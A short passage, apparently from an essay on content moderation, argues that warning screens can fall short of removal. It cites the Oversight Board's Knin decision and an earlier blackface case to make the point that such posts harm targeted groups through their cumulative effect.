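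Milder action may also prevent too little harm. In its Knin decision, the Oversight Board cites an earlier case about blackface, in which a majority of the Board found that labels and warning screens would not have adequately protected people from the cumulative effect of such posts. A warning may be enough for an occasional reader who sees one demeaning joke, but someone in the targeted group may see dozens of jokes with warnings.
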